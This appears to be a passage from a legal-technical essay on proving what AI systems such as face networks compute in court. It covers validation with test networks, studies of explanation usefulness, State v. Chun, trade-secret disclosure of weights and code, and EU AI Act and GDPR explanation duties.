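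For face geometry, a laboratory could build some networks that use jaw width and others that use stubble, then give them to analysts without saying which is which. The stubble networks would matter most, because a careless analyst would be most likely to get them wrong. If the analysts tested 59 stubble networks without wrongly detecting face geometry in any of them, the laboratory could say with 95% confidence that the false positive rate was below 5%. At a rate of 5%, the chance of 59 correct results in a row is just under 5%. Training 59 small networks is manageable, but training 59 commercial face recognisers would be expensive.

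The rate would apply only to similar networks. A test network built to use jaw width may hold it in one place, while a commercial network spreads it over hundreds of units that also carry other information. According to the note to the redrafted Rule 707, judges should consider whether anyone has validated a system in circumstances "sufficiently similar to the case at hand", and an opposing expert would question whether the test networks are similar enough. Even so, a rate from an imperfect set of test networks would be far better than none.

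### Whether the evidence helps people decide

Rule 702 requires testimony to help the jury, and an explanation may be correct without helping. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose measuring an explanation by how much it improves a decision. They calculate the best average score achievable with the available information, subtract the best achievable without it, and compare the difference with people's actual improvement.

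One of their experiments was a small audit with a known answer. They trained two language models, one on toxic internet comments and the other on non-toxic ones. An auditor saw a piece of text, a model's continuation of it, and descriptions of the one to five most important features that a sparse autoencoder had found in the model. The auditor had to say whether the model had been trained on toxic comments.

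One or two features did not improve the auditor's accuracy. Three improved it by 2 percentage points, four by 3 and five by 4. Three features already contained nearly everything an ideal auditor would need, so this auditor evidently failed to use them. But the auditor was a language model, Qwen3-14B, imitating a person, and its task was to identify a model's training data rather than a computation. The result is therefore only indirect evidence about what a jury would learn from an expert.

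Guo and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Highlighting the words that influenced an AI system's output improved people's accuracy by 10 points, and highlighting random words improved it by 7, but the estimates were too uncertain to show clearly that the first worked better. The random highlights cannot have helped by explaining the system, though they may have made people read more carefully. A judge should therefore be cautious about a study in which explanations helped mock jurors, unless the study also tested a false explanation for comparison.

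### Reading the code in *State v. Chun*

*State v. Chun* (2008) was a long dispute in New Jersey over what a measuring device computes. Twenty defendants charged with drink-driving challenged the Alcotest, a machine that estimates blood alcohol from breath. The state's Supreme Court appointed a retired judge to hear the scientific evidence. The defendants wanted the source code, but the manufacturer, Draeger, at first resisted handing it over. Two software firms eventually reviewed it, one for each side.

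The defendants' reviewers criticised much of the programming. For example, the software averaged a series of readings by averaging the first two, then averaging that result with the third, and so on. With four readings, the last counts for half of the result and the first for only an eighth. The review also found an error that could affect the result when a person had to give a third breath sample. The court ordered that error to be corrected but held that the Alcotest was reliable enough to use, with some further safeguards.

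Code review worked here because the Alcotest was meant to follow a stated procedure. Reviewers could compare the code with that procedure and ask whether any difference would change someone's result. Reviewing a face network's code in the same way would not show whether its weights make it measure faces. The closest equivalent would be giving both sides the same frozen copy of the weights and enough computing power to probe and patch it.

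*Chun* also suggests that a court can rely on a system without requiring its internals to be flawless. The judges knew the code had flaws and considered whether they affected the result. But they were deciding whether the machine measured alcohol accurately. In a BIPA or discrimination case, using a perfectly accurate network can still be illegal because of what it computes to produce its output.

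### Who controls the model

The company that made the network holds most of the evidence in such disputes. An outsider with an ordinary account can run only input tests. Probes and interventions require activations or a working copy of the network, and comparing it with untrained networks also requires its design and the rules for setting its initial weights.

Companies often object that disclosure would expose trade secrets. American courts have disagreed about this objection even for the same product, TrueAllele, a program that interprets mixed DNA samples. In *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)* (2015), a California appeals court refused to make the developer disclose the source code to the defence. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court ordered disclosure under a protective order, which restricts who may see the code and how they may use it. Afroze sees this disagreement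 as a reason for a law that sets a minimum level of disclosure.

A protective order could cover weights too, and the company could keep them on its own computers while the other side's expert submitted experiments to run on them. This would protect the weights better than handing over a copy, but the company might be able to see which tests the expert ran. A neutral operator would avoid this problem, as would an expert appointed by the judge, which the federal rules allow.

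The expert also needs access to the right version of the network. A lawsuit may take years, and the company may have replaced the network before the expert gets access. Draeger's machines ran a numbered software version that everyone could identify. A plaintiff suing over a network should ask early for an order to preserve the weights, the software that aligns photographs, and records that show which version processed each person's face.

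The company's interests also affect what it investigates. It can say that the criteria are unknown if its engineers never look, but if they probe a face network and find nose widths in it, they have created evidence for a plaintiff. Lawyers can reduce this risk by hiring a consultant to run the tests privately, because American procedure usually protects the opinions of a consultant who will not testify. The company can then call an expert only if the results are favourable. Plaintiffs can do the same once they have access, and they have just as much reason to keep searching for a positive result. Neither side's expert is likely to volunteer failed tests, so the order granting access should require both sides to log every run that their testifying experts rely on or supervise.

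### European duties to explain

In the United States, a party usually has to sue before it can demand an explanation. European law requires companies to do some of the explaining in advance. Annex IV of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to document the system's "general logic" and an assessment of the technical measures needed to help people interpret its outputs. Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Mahale quotes both provisions from the Act as amended in July 2026.

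The two duties fall on different companies. The provider that built the system writes the technical file, while the deployer, such as an employer that bought the software, owes the explanation to the person affected by a decision. An employer will rarely have the weights, so its explanation can hardly be better than what the provider tells it. Neither provision mentions circuits or probes. Mahale tried to turn circuits into six versions of a filing, three for people overseeing a system and three for people affected by it, but none was stable enough to pass even the most lenient version of the proposed filing rule. A provider might do better to describe the inputs, the training and the results of input tests, and claim less about the model's internals.

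The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a related right to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The EU's Court of Justice held that the company responsible must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data, in a form the person can understand. Sending a complex formula does not meet this requirement, but telling the customer how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different may be enough.

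"Actually applied" seems to rule out a plausible explanation that does not match the system. But an input test alone can show a customer that an extra €300 a month would have secured the contract, and that statement can be true whatever the system computes internally. Such statements would be correct even for the earlier network, which carried only d − 0.45w and never computed the ratio. They are enough for someone who wants to check the data or contest the refusal, but they would not show whether the system had used a neighbourhood as a proxy for ethnic origin.

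The Court also ruled that a company claiming trade secrecy must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest against the customer's and decides how much to disclose. This procedure is more predictable than the American cases on TrueAllele, but it requires an authority that can understand the information.

The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, gives market surveillance authorities a similar power over high-risk systems. They may demand source code if they need it to check compliance and other methods have proved insufficient. A separate annex is better suited to neural networks because it lets the outside bodies that certify some systems, mainly biometric ones, request the trained model and its parameters.
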